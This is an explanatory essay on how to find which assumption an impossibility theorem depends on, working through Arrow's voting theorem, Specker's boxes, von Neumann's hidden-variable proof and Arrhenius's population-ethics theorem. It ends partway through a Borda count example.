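# How to find which assumption an impossibility theorem depends on

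## What it means for an impossibility theorem to depend on an axiom

An impossibility theorem proves that nothing of a certain kind can have every property on some list, even though each property looks reasonable on its own. The best-known example, from voting theory, is the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a handful of conditions that most people would accept at first. Physicists have many such results, which they call no-go theorems. AI safety researchers have added more, for instance about agents that resist shutdown and inferring a person's values from their behaviour.

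The conditions are usually called "axioms", which can mislead. Arrow regarded his own conditions as value judgments, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) he recognised that satisfying all of them is sometimes not even desirable. For anyone trying to find out why a theorem holds, an axiom is any assumption from which the contradiction follows, whether or not the author called it one.

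Once an impossibility theorem is proved, at least one of its assumptions has to be given up, and people naturally ask which axiom the theorem "really" depends on. A wrong answer can have serious consequences. No-go theorems have stopped whole research programmes in physics, yet Dardashti (2021) argues in *No-go Theorems* that the lessons one may draw from them differ from those people have often drawn. According to nLab's *no-go theorem*, because such theorems rest on assumptions, they are often used in practice to bring out loopholes in common arguments. To find a loophole, one has to identify the right assumption to question.

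### Three boxes

*Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells a parable by Ernst Specker that contains about the smallest impossibility theorem there is. A seer puts three boxes in front of each man who wants to marry his daughter. Each box either holds a gem or is empty, and the suitor must predict which hold gems. Because there are three boxes and only two states, every prediction puts at least two boxes in the same state. The seer tells the suitor to open two boxes he predicted to be alike, and one always holds a gem while the other is empty.

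Write $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ for the contents of the boxes, with 1 for a gem and 0 for none. The suitors' bad luck suggests three constraints:

$$X_1 \neq X_2, \qquad X_2 \neq X_3, \qquad X_1 \neq X_3.$$

Any two of these can hold together. The contents 0, 1, 0, for example, satisfy $X_1 \neq X_2$ and $X_2 \neq X_3$. All three cannot. If boxes 1 and 3 both differ from box 2, and there are only two states to be in, then boxes 1 and 3 match. (Nobody in the story runs into the contradiction, because, as *Contextuality beyond the Kochen-Specker theorem* (2016) sets out the scenario, one can open any two boxes together but never all three.)

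There is no good answer to which constraint is responsible, because renumbering the boxes can turn any one of the constraints into any other. Any objection to $X_1 \neq X_3$ therefore applies equally to the others. The constraints cannot all hold, but if any one is removed, the rest can. Logicians call such a collection a minimal inconsistent set, and computer scientists call it a minimal unsatisfiable set.

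### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's axioms do not resemble one another the way the three constraints do, which can make one axiom seem solely responsible for the impossibility. We need to state the axioms exactly before judging whether it is.

Take a set $X$ of at least three options and a finite number $n$ of voters, two or more. Each voter $i$ has a preference relation $R_i$, where $x R_i y$ means that $i$ weakly prefers $x$ to $y$, or in other words likes $x$ at least as much. If $x R_i y$ but not $y R_i x$, then $i$ strictly prefers $x$, written $x P_i y$. If both hold, $i$ is indifferent. Arrow assumed that every voter's preferences have two properties:

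- Completeness: for all $x$ and $y$, either $x R_i y$ or $y R_i x$ (or both). The voter can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: for all $x$, $y$ and $z$, if $x R_i y$ and $y R_i z$, then $x R_i z$.

A relation with both properties is a weak ordering, a ranking from best to worst with ties allowed. A profile is a list $\langle R_1, \dots, R_n \rangle$ with one weak ordering for each voter. A social welfare function $f$ takes a profile and returns a social preference relation $R$, with strict part $P$. The five conditions on $f$ are these.

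- Unrestricted domain: $f$ returns a result for every list of $n$ weak orderings of $X$. Three options have 13 weak orderings, so with three voters $f$ must handle $13^3 = 2{,}197$ profiles.
- Social ordering: whatever the profile, $R$ is complete and transitive.
- The Pareto condition: if $x P_i y$ for every voter $i$, then $x P y$. Society follows a unanimous strict preference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): take two profiles $\langle R_i \rangle$ and $\langle R_i^* \rangle$. If every $R_i$ agrees with $R_i^*$ on the pair $\{x, y\}$, then $f\langle R_i \rangle$ agrees with $f\langle R_i^* \rangle$ on that pair. In the American presidential election of 2000, the social ranking of Gore against Bush could not depend on where voters put Nader.
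- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter $d$ such that, for every profile and every $x$ and $y$, $x P_d y$ implies $x P y$.

Arrow's theorem is that, with at least three options and finitely many voters, no $f$ satisfies all five.

The exact wording of an axiom matters. One variant of IIA in circulation checks only whether each voter weakly prefers $x$ to $y$ in both profiles, so it doesn't distinguish strict preference for $x$ from indifference. This variant is more demanding than IIA, so an impossibility theorem that needs it is a weaker result. "Dictator" also has a technical meaning, which can differ from the ordinary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an imaginary committee of three on which one member, Zelig, always copies whoever sits next to him. Under majority voting he is always on the winning side, so he counts as a dictator although he controls nothing. This can happen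 only because his copying rules out many profiles. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator is someone who wins even when everybody else disagrees, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning. How objectionable it is to violate one axiom can therefore depend on which other axioms are in force.

The number of conditions in Arrow's theorem depends partly on whether an axiom is stated separately or built into a definition. Campbell and Kelly (2002), in *Impossibility theorems in the arrovian framework*, list five, including the transitivity of the social ranking. Arrow built the social ordering condition into his definition of a social welfare function, which leaves four. An axiom inside a definition is easy to overlook, but James Buchanan noticed this one and in 1954 criticised Arrow for transferring to groups a property that belongs to individual choice.

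Pairwise majority voting shows how the conditions can conflict. Suppose three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A, and the social preference forms a cycle. Condorcet discovered this in the eighteenth century. Arrow showed that every other procedure also fails one of the conditions.

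### Why logic singles out no axiom

Suppose the axioms of some theorem are $A_1, \dots, A_k$ and that they form a minimal inconsistent set. The theorem is the statement that they are not all true. For each $i$, that statement is logically equivalent to a conditional:

$$\neg(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_k) \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \Big(\bigwedge_{j \neq i} A_j\Big) \Rightarrow \neg A_i.$$

An impossibility theorem with five axioms has five equivalent forms, and in each one, four of the axioms imply that the fifth fails. If the set of axioms is minimal, any four of them can be satisfied together, so none of these implications is vacuous.

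In most textbooks, Arrow's theorem is that any rule satisfying the other conditions is a dictatorship. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) treats the theorem as a characterisation, with dictatorships as the only rules that satisfy both Pareto and IIA. This characterisation is exact when nobody reports ties. When the dictator is indifferent, other voters may decide the outcome, and some of the resulting rules violate IIA, according to *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009). In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) instead state that any procedure satisfying unrestricted domain, Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship produces an intransitive result for some profile. They note that this is logically equivalent to the dictatorship form.

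The mathematics is the same in the dictatorship and cycle versions, but a reader who sees only the dictatorship version may conclude that democracy is in trouble. The cycle version alone may suggest that groups simply do not have coherent rankings, which is much less alarming.

Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, imagines a database with four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one entry has to be dropped or weakened, but logic does not settle which. People have to choose on other grounds, such as a wish to lose as little information as possible, or a view about which beliefs are more firmly entrenched. They could weaken the first entry to "all European swans except the one in the trap are white", or further to "all European swans except some of the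 Swedish ones are white". The axioms of an impossibility theorem present the same choice, because they cannot all hold together.

### Three senses of "load-bearing"

People call an axiom load-bearing when the impossibility depends on it more than on the others, which can mean three things. The axiom may be necessary, so that the contradiction disappears without it. Escape examples, which satisfy every axiom except one, establish this. The axiom may instead be easy to relax, so that a slightly weaker condition allows acceptable solutions. Weakening it by degrees shows how easy. Or the axiom may be active in the proof, meaning that the decisive step relies on it. Going through the proof line by line shows where it is used. For Arrow's theorem, these three tests give different answers.

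All five of Arrow's conditions are necessary for the impossibility. Pairwise majority voting violates only social ordering, a dictatorship violates only non-dictatorship, and there are similar examples for the other three. Every member of a minimal inconsistent set is necessary by definition, so a test for necessity cannot rank the members, but it can identify a redundant axiom. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) mentions an example in a footnote. Arrow's original 1951 statement of his theorem contained a minor error. Blau found it in 1957 and published a correct statement, and Arrow later noted that Blau's version included a redundant axiom.

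A theorem may also need an axiom only in a weaker form. Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds without unrestricted domain, but Arrow already knew that he had assumed more than he needed. A typical proof works if voters can have any preferences over some three of the options. Le Breton and Weymark add that the result still holds if voters never report ties. So ruling out a few odd profiles probably won't avoid the impossibility.

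We can distinguish between the axioms by how little we need to relax each one to get an acceptable result, though we have to judge which changes are small and which results are acceptable. In *The Possibility-Impossibility Boundary in Social Choice*, Campbell and Kelly (1997) looked for what they call favourable trade-offs, which get far away from dictatorship without departing much from the spirit of the original conditions. They found little prospect of such trade-offs except with IIA, where even a very small relaxation allows rules that are far from dictatorial.

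Weakening one of the other axioms can remove the impossibility but leave only unattractive rules. Transitivity is an example. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that requiring transitivity only of strict social preference, and not of indifference, is compatible with the rest of Arrow's conditions, though he admitted that few people would like the rule he had found. Allan Gibbard then showed that every rule available this way is an oligarchy. Some group gets its way whenever all its members strictly agree, and each member can block any strict social preference that goes against their own. If the group is small, the rule is close to a dictatorship, and if it includes everyone, a single objector is enough to produce a tie.

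Weakening the Pareto condition achieves even less. Robert Wilson replaced it with citizens' sovereignty, which requires only that there be no pair of options for which society strictly prefers one to the other regardless of what anyone thinks. There is still a single voter whose preferences society always follows or, in the new case, always reverses. Mossel (2009), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity*, dropped this requirement too and identified every rule that satisfies IIA and transitivity when voters' rankings are strict. Under each such rule, the options fall into blocks, which society ranks in a fixed order. Within a block of two options, any non-constant rule works, but within a larger block, society again always follows or always reverses one voter's preferences.

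Campbell and Kelly's *t or 1 - t* (1993) shows that, for any fraction $t$, either some individual dictates over a set containing at least a fraction $t$ of the options, or at least a fraction $1 - t$ of the ordered pairs have a social ranking that individual preferences cannot affect. When $t$ is one half, either someone dictates over at least half the options or the ranking is fixed for at least half the pairs. Mossel's blocks make it easy to see why. If every block holds less than a fraction $t$ of the options, then less than a fraction $t$ of the pairs lie inside a block, so more than a fraction $1 - t$ straddle two blocks whose order is fixed.

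How much we lose by relaxing unrestricted domain depends on the voters. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Duncan Black proved that majority voting among an odd number of such voters always yields a proper ranking. Where political opinion does run from left to right, we lose little by relaxing the axiom. But Le Breton and Weymark report that some version of Arrow's impossibility still holds for most other preference domains of interest to economists.

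There is hardly any room to weaken non-dictatorship. Only dictatorships satisfy the other conditions, so any substitute consistent with those conditions would have to allow a dictator.

Even if IIA is the axiom to give up, how much we lose by giving it up can depend on which weaker condition replaces it. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020), Holliday and Pacuit defend a voting method called Split Cycle, which avoids Arrow's theorem by weakening IIA and also requiring only that the relation "x defeats y" contain no cycles, instead of requiring a full ranking. They show that neither change is enough alone.

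Examining how a proof uses each axiom gives another, less stable picture of dependence. The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* presents a standard proof in which one voter's power over a single pair of options spreads to every pair. Unrestricted domain supplies the profiles, Pareto and transitivity link the comparisons, and IIA makes the conclusion general. Non-dictatorship is used only afterwards, to contradict the conclusion that this voter is a dictator. The chapter recommends a second proof as the one that best shows what IIA does, which suggests that how prominent an axiom looks depends partly on the choice of proof.

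Livson and Prokopenko build on D'Antoni's work on the case without ties. They assume unrestricted domain, Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship, and derive a profile for which the social preference has a cycle. Non-dictatorship is a premise here, while the transitivity of the social ranking, which linked the steps in the textbook proof, no longer is. Arguing in this direction also gives a stronger theorem, because for some profile the cycle includes every option. A cycle among only three of ten options could still leave a fourth preferred to all the others.

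## Listing every assumption, including the unstated ones

You can't find the assumption an impossibility theorem depends on if it isn't on your list. Authors usually number the conditions they expect readers to dispute and leave the rest in definitions, notation or a phrase such as "let $N$ be a finite set". The contradiction may depend just as much on these unnumbered assumptions. One way to find them is to restate the theorem for someone who doesn't know the field's conventions, answering six questions along the way.

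1. What is the input? No solution can use information that the input omits.
2. What is the output? A full ranking is more to ask for than a winner.
3. For which inputs must there be an output?
4. How many things of each kind are there, and is the number finite?
5. What background mathematics does the proof use?
6. Does any definition also make a claim? "Let $d$ be the voter who decides every election" assumes that there is such a voter.

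### What the four-condition version of Arrow's theorem leaves out

Social ordering is not the only assumption that the four-condition version leaves to the phrase "social welfare function".

The input consists only of rankings. A voter who slightly prefers A to B can submit the same ranking as a voter whom B would ruin, so no rule can account for the difference in how strongly they prefer A. Letting voters supply richer information is one known way to avoid the impossibility. Every voter must also be able to compare every pair of options.

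The output is a single ranking for each profile, so a rule that picks a voter by lottery and adopts that voter's ranking is not a social welfare function. The ranking must also be complete. Suppose society ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$ only when every voter does. The resulting relation is transitive, respects unanimous strict preferences, ranks each pair using only voters' preferences over that pair, and has no dictator. The theorem does not rule it out because it is incomplete, leaving $x$ and $y$ unranked whenever one voter strictly prefers $x$ and another strictly prefers $y$.

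The definition of the rule can itself contain assumptions, such as whether ties are allowed. Chatterjee and Sen (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*, define the rule as a function from lists of strict rankings to a strict ranking, so neither voters nor society can be indifferent. They then state Wilson's theorem on weakening Pareto and list three kinds of surviving rule: dictatorships, reversed dictatorships and a "null" rule. In Wilson's theorem the null rule makes society indifferent between all options, which their definition excludes, so their statement is still true but one of its three cases is empty. Livson and Prokopenko instead let the rule return a relation that need not be transitive, so they have to state transitivity as a separate condition.

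Arrow's theorem also needs at least three options and a finite number of voters. With two options, majority voting satisfies everything. As *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) recounts, Fishburn proved that Arrow's conditions do not require a dictator when there are infinitely many voters. One can build a suitable rule by dividing all groups of voters into winning and losing groups such that:

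- of any group and its complement, exactly one wins;
- the overlap of two winning groups also wins;
- no finite group wins.

Society then weakly prefers $x$ to $y$ if the voters who do so form a winning group. The third requirement rules out a dictator, who would be a winning group of one. If the electorate is finite, no such division exists, because either the whole electorate or the empty group would have to win, and both are finite.

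Proving that such a division exists for infinitely many voters also requires a background mathematical assumption, a weak form of the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. Mihara later proved that Fishburn's result fails for voting methods that a computer could carry out, so an infinite electorate avoids the impossibility only under a rule that nobody could use.

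Finiteness is easy to miss partly because some formal languages cannot express it. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2011) reports that Grandi and Endriss showed that Arrow's theorem is equivalent to the claim that a certain set of first-order sentences has no finite model. No set of first-order sentences can require a model to be finite while allowing every finite size, so the finiteness assumption has to be stated separately.

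### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

Leaving an assumption unexamined had larger consequences in physics. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. A hidden-variable theory would add facts that settle each result in advance, so the probabilities would reflect only our ignorance of those facts. In a 1932 book, the mathematician John von Neumann gave a proof that many physicists believed ruled out such theories.

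Quantum mechanics represents each physical quantity, such as energy, by a mathematical object called a Hermitian operator, whose eigenvalues are the possible results of measuring the quantity. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, identify four assumptions in the proof, using von Neumann's own labels:

- A′: in any ensemble (a large collection of systems), each physical quantity $\mathcal{R}$ has an average value $\operatorname{Exp}(\mathcal{R})$, which is not negative if the quantity cannot be.
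- B′: averages are additive, so that $\operatorname{Exp}(a\mathcal{R} + b\mathcal{S}) = a\operatorname{Exp}(\mathcal{R}) + b\operatorname{Exp}(\mathcal{S})$, even if no experiment can measure $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ together.
- I: physical quantities correspond one-to-one to Hermitian operators, and if $\mathcal{R}$ corresponds to $R$, then $f(\mathcal{R})$ corresponds to $f(R)$.
- II: if $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ correspond to $R$ and $S$, then $\mathcal{R} + \mathcal{S}$ corresponds to $R + S$.

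From these assumptions von Neumann derived the standard quantum formula for averages, $\operatorname{Exp}(\mathcal{R}) = \operatorname{Tr}(UR)$, where the operator $U$ describes the ensemble. Hidden variables would pick out ensembles in which every quantity has a definite value, but no choice of $U$ describes such an ensemble.

The contradiction is easy to see for an electron's spin. In suitable units, a measurement of spin along the $x$ axis gives $+1$ or $-1$, and so does a measurement along the $y$ axis. The operators $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ each square to 1, and $\sigma_x\sigma_y = -\sigma_y\sigma_x$. Therefore

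$$(\sigma_x + \sigma_y)^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + \sigma_x\sigma_y + \sigma_y\sigma_x = 2,$$

and a measurement of $\sigma_x + \sigma_y$ can give only $\sqrt{2}$ or $-\sqrt{2}$. If hidden variables fixed all three results, the average of each quantity would simply be its value, and B′ would make the third value the sum of the first two. That sum is $-2$, 0 or 2.

Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, objected that B′ is true of quantum states but that there is no justification for requiring it of hidden states. Measuring $\sigma_x + \sigma_y$ requires turning the magnet to a third orientation, which is a different experiment from measuring $\sigma_x or \sigma_y$ alone, so its result need not be the sum of the results those measurements would have given. The hidden states only have to give the right averages when mixed together.

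Bell backed this up with a working model. Its hidden variable is a number $\lambda$, spread evenly between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. For a particle prepared with spin $+1$ along $x$, and with a convenient choice of coordinates, his rule gives these results:

| Range of $\lambda$ | $\sigma_x$ | $\sigma_y$ | $\sigma_x + \sigma_y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.5$ to $-0.354$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-\sqrt{2}$ |
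| $-0.354$ to $0$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $+\sqrt{2}$ |
| $0$ to $0.5$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $+\sqrt{2}$ |

The last column is not the sum of the other two in any row, but its average over $\lambda$ is the sum of their averages. The three averages are 1, 0 and 1, as quantum mechanics predicts. The last is 1 because $\sqrt{2}$ occurs about 85% of the time and $-\sqrt{2}$ about 15%. Bell only wanted to show that von Neumann's argument had not excluded models of this kind, and he attached no physical significance to $\lambda$.

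The philosopher Grete Hermann had raised the objection in 1935. She wrote that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls with this assumption". She accepted that averages add up in any ensemble of systems that share a quantum state. But a hidden variable would select a subset of those systems by some new feature, and nobody had shown that averages add up there too. Assuming that they do means assuming that no such feature affects the results, which is what the proof was supposed to show. Her criticism had little effect at the time.

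*Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (Bub 2010) and *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks 2018) argue that Hermann and Bell misread the proof, and that B′ is a definition. Von Neumann pointed out that when two quantities cannot be measured together, there are no instructions for measuring their sum. On this reading, he therefore defined the sum as the quantity whose average in every ensemble equals the sum of the two quantities' averages, so B′ cannot be false. In Bell's model, the sum defined this way takes the values 0 and 2. The operator $\sigma_x + \sigma_y$ has different eigenvalues, so it cannot represent that sum, and assumption II fails.

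Bub and Dieks conclude that von Neumann proved something correct and interesting, namely that a hidden-variable theory has to break the link between physical quantities and operators. David Bohm's 1952 hidden-variable theory breaks this link. Bub gives Bohm's example of a particle at rest in a box. Measuring its momentum gives a non-zero result, in either direction with equal probability, because the measurement itself sets the particle moving.

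Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann's assumptions contain a second definition of the sum. By II, $\mathcal{R} + \mathcal{S}$ can be the quantity that corresponds to the operator $R + S$. B′ is then a substantive claim about averages, and one can drop it for the hidden ensembles while keeping A′, I, II and every prediction of quantum mechanics. They add that von Neumann blamed only I and II for the contradiction and seems never to have considered B′.

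Both sides accept the mathematics. The four assumptions characterise the sum in two ways, and if we treat one as the definition, the other becomes the claim that fails. A good premise list would have one line defining the sum and another asserting that it has the other property. Historians and physicists still disagree about which definition von Neumann had in mind. *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020) takes the middle position that the result is correct and not circular, but that von Neumann read too much into it. *Hidden Variables* (2024) tries to rehabilitate his analysis. Hidden variables are possible on either reading, since Bell's model works on both.

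Von Neumann stated B′ explicitly. Bell then examined a stronger argument, based on a theorem by Andrew Gleason, that requires additivity only for quantities that can be measured together. The contradiction still follows if the system's state space has three or more dimensions. Bell traced it to an assumption nobody had stated, that the result of measuring a quantity does not depend on what else one measures at the same time. Physicists now call this noncontextuality. Bell constructed another artificial model in which results do depend on the accompanying measurements, and the contradiction disappeared.

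Mermin and Schack find the same assumption in von Neumann's notation. Anyone who writes $\operatorname{Exp}(\mathcal{R})$, with $\mathcal{R}$ as the only argument, has assumed that the average does not depend on how one measures $\mathcal{R}$. Specker's three boxes involve it too. We wrote $X_1$ for the contents of box 1 regardless of which other box the suitor opens. If the contents could depend on the other box, all three of his bad experiences would be consistent. The arguments of every function in a theorem are therefore worth checking, because the author has assumed that anything left out makes no difference.

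### Small steps between welfare levels

In one example from population ethics, the extra assumption looks like a harmless technicality. A population axiology ranks possible populations by how good they are, given the number of people and how well their lives go. Many such rankings imply what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of wonderful lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) set out to show that no axiology can satisfy even quite modest requirements. The theorem now known as his sixth has five conditions, roughly as follows.

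- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anybody's in the second, then the first is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: giving enough people very good lives instead of barely good ones makes up for a slight loss to one person.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one person is made up for if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level.
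- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of good lives would be at least as good as adding them.
- Weak Quality Addition: there is some number of very bad lives such that adding them, along with any number of barely good lives, is no better than adding enough very good lives.

A list of premises should spell out the quantifiers in conditions like these. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, Thornley notes that Arrhenius's version of Weak Quality Addition began "for any population, there is", which allows the number of very bad lives to vary with the population. The proof needs one number that works for every population. This makes the condition slightly more demanding, though Thornley still finds it compelling.

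The proof also uses a background assumption called Finite Fine-Grainedness: one can get from any welfare level to any other in a finite number of slight steps. General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism each allow a slight loss to one person, and Arrhenius applies them repeatedly to take somebody from a very good life to a very bad one. If no finite series of slight losses connects the two, the argument never reaches the very bad life.

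The philosopher Teruji Thomas calls this assumption Small Steps and challenges it in *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018). A thought experiment by Roger Crisp, retold by Thornley, gives some reason to doubt it. A soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster with mild pleasures, which can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day improves the oyster's life by the same small amount, but many people think no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

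We can model this by giving each life a pair of scores $(h, l)$, where $h$ measures higher goods such as autonomy and love, and $l$ measures lower goods such as sensual pleasure. Higher goods take priority, and lower goods only break ties. Haydn's life might score $(3, 0)$ and the oyster's $(0, m)$, where $m$ grows with every day the oyster lives. A difference in welfare is slight only if it leaves $h$ unchanged, so no series of slight improvements leads from the oyster's life to Haydn's. We compare populations by adding up each score across everyone and again giving higher goods priority. Thornley calls this view Lexical Totalism.

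Lexical Totalism satisfies all five of Arrhenius's conditions. It satisfies General Non-Extreme Priority because the person who loses slightly gives up only lower goods, while anyone who gets a very good life instead of a barely good one gains higher goods, so a single beneficiary is enough. It satisfies Non-Elitism because enough beneficiaries together gain at least as much as the one person loses. It satisfies Weak Quality Addition because adding very good lives raises the total of higher goods, while adding very bad lives along with barely good ones lowers it. The view also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because no number of barely good lives contains any higher goods. The sixth theorem is therefore false without Finite Fine-Grainedness.

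Arrhenius's second and third theorems depend on the assumption in another way. Their proofs still work without it, but according to Thornley, one of their conditions, Inequality Aversion, loses its appeal. We should therefore look for unstated assumptions in the reasons for accepting each condition as well as in the derivation.

Thornley argues that denying Finite Fine-Grainedness avoids the impossibility only until we account for risk. Real choices carry risk, so we need to rank prospects, which assign probabilities to different populations. Thornley replaces the slight losses in Arrhenius's conditions with slight increases in the risk of a loss. Whatever the structure of welfare, a probability can rise from 0 to 1 in finitely many small steps, and Thornley proves that no ranking of prospects satisfies the revised conditions.

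Lexical views also have odd implications under risk. If we weight scores by probability, a one-in-a-trillion chance of Haydn's life is better than the certainty of any oyster life, however long. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, had already used risk against a less precise lexical view of Parfit's, which holds that each additional life worth living adds undiminished value, yet no number of drab lives is better than many excellent ones. Let A be the excellent population, Z a drab one, and Z+ a drab population ten times the size of Z. Most people would prefer Z+ for certain to a gamble that yields A with a tiny probability and otherwise Z. Suppose they would do so even when the chance of A is one in a hundred. Then the gap in value between A and Z is less than a hundred times the gap between Z+ and Z. But if additional lives add undiminished value, a large enough drab population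 exceeds Z by more than that, so it is better than A, which contradicts the view.

Lexical views have a drawback even without risk. *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean* points out that, given an assumption about how much possible lives differ, these views imply that there is some good life that no number of only slightly worse lives can outweigh.

Arrhenius's sixth theorem needs Finite Fine-Grainedness, but the underlying conflict probably remains without it. Someone who finds the risky conditions as plausible as the original ones therefore gains little by giving up the assumption.

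### Correcting and checking the list

Blau found an error in the domain condition of Arrow's 1951 theorem, which required only that there be some three options that voters could rank in any way. A proof based on those three options establishes a dictator only over them. Suppose there are three wines and two beers, and everyone prefers every wine to every beer but may otherwise rank them in any order. A rule could place all the wines above all the beers, with one voter deciding the order of the wines and another the order of the beers. This rule satisfies social ordering, Pareto and IIA, but nobody dictates over all five drinks. Blau's correction fixed this, and later versions of the theorem require the rule to handle every profile.

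A proof assistant can catch this kind of slip. It is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the stated hypotheses and definitions, so it would reject an unsupported jump from "dictator over three options" to "dictator". Geist and Endriss report that Wiedijk (2007) and Nipkow (2009) checked proofs of Arrow's theorem in the proof assistants Mizar and Isabelle, respectively. They note that verification forces people to formalise a problem fully, which often gives them a deeper understanding of its subtleties. To get a proof accepted, one has to state what type of thing a preference is and whether the set of voters is finite.

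*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) uses the proof assistant Lean to prove a theorem by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, which gives conditions under which an agent's choices between lotteries maximise the expected value of some utility function. The proof states completeness, transitivity and an independence axiom (different from Arrow's) explicitly, and handles continuity with Lean's topology library. Because completeness is listed separately, anybody can remove it to see where the proof breaks. The bibliography of *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive of formalised mathematics, includes a 2026 paper by Chen, Eltschig, Kominers, Ono and Zhang with a title that refers to "assumption accounting" for Aumann's theorem. According to that theorem, people who start with the same probabilities cannot knowingly agree to disagree.

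Lean can warn about a hypothesis that a proof never uses, and it can list the foundational principles a proof relies on, such as the axiom of choice. But these checks can't identify every redundant axiom, because a proof may use an axiom that the others already imply or that a different proof wouldn't need.

A proof assistant also can't check whether an assumption is reasonable. Bell found no mistake in von Neumann's mathematics, and Lean would presumably have accepted the derivation. But a formal version needs a single definition of $\mathcal{R} + \mathcal{S}$ before using it, so von Neumann would have had to choose either B′ or II as the definition and list the other as a hypothesis.

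## Testing each axiom with an example that satisfies all the others

Once we have a full list of axioms, we can test each one by looking for an escape example, which violates that axiom and satisfies all the others. If no such example exists, the other axioms already contradict each other, so the tested axiom is redundant and can be dropped from the theorem. Failing to find an example doesn't prove that none exists, but in small cases a computer can search every possibility.

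The example must satisfy the other axioms exactly as the theorem states them, which is easy to get wrong. Plurality rule ranks candidates by how many voters put them first. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) says it satisfies Arrow's conditions other than IIA, but admits in a footnote that this is not quite accurate. If everyone ranks the candidates A, B, C, neither B nor C gets any first-place votes, so plurality rule ties them even though everyone prefers B to C. It therefore violates Pareto as well as IIA, and can't show that either condition is necessary.

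### Escape examples for Arrow's theorem

Each rule below breaks one of Arrow's assumptions and satisfies the rest. Social ordering gets two rows because it requires both transitivity and completeness.

| Assumption dropped | Rule | How the rule breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-dictatorship | Adopt voter 1's ranking | Voter 1 always wins |
| Pareto | Declare all options tied | Unanimous preferences have no effect |
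| IIA | Borda count | The ranking of A against B can depend on C |
| Transitivity of the social ranking | Pairwise majority | The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce a cycle |
| Completeness of the social ranking | Rank $x$ at least as high as $y$ only if every voter does | Strict disagreement leaves a pair unranked |
| Unrestricted domain | Pairwise majority, for an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences | The rule covers no other profiles |
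| At least three options | Majority voting | There are only two options |

(Fishburn's winning and losing groups do the same job for the assumption that the number of voters is finite.)

Voter 1's ranking is complete and transitive, agrees with any unanimous preference, and ranks each pair independently of other options. The constant tie is also complete and transitive. It satisfies IIA because it never changes, and it has no dictator because society never strictly prefers one option to another. Pairwise majority ranks each pair using only the votes on that pair, follows unanimous preferences, and lets no single voter prevail against everyone else. The check for the rule in the completeness row is in the previous section.

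Pairwise majority fails transitivity with two voters as well as with three. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks the options CAB and another ranks them BCA. They disagree about A against B and about B against C, so both pairs tie. Transitivity then requires A to be at least as good as C, but both voters prefer C. Adding voters who are indifferent between all the options changes nothing, so the rule fails for any electorate of two or more.

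Those two rankings are single-peaked if we place the options along a line in the order B, C, A. This is why the domain row needs an odd number of voters. For an even number, Hervé Moulin adds a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking. In the example, a phantom who ranks the options BCA settles both ties, and the social ranking is BCA. The phantom can't overturn a unanimous preference because the real voters outnumber it. Because its ranking is fixed, the result for one pair still doesn't depend on voters' preferences over another.

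Restricting the domain also means checking non-dictatorship again, as the example of Zelig's committee showed. If every single-peaked profile is allowed, any voter can be outvoted by all the others, so nobody is a dictator.

Which assumption an example tests can depend on how we wrote the list. Maskin defines a social welfare function as one that always returns an ordering, so majority rule doesn't qualify on profiles that produce cycles. He therefore treats a majority cycle as a violation of unrestricted domain. In our list, transitivity is a separate assumption, so majority rule returns a result for every profile and the cycles violate transitivity.

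### The Borda count

The Borda count awards points according to each option's position in each voter's ranking. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose five voters rank three options, and two of the voters then change their rankings:

| | Three voters | Two voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | ABC | BCA | 6 | 7 | 2 |
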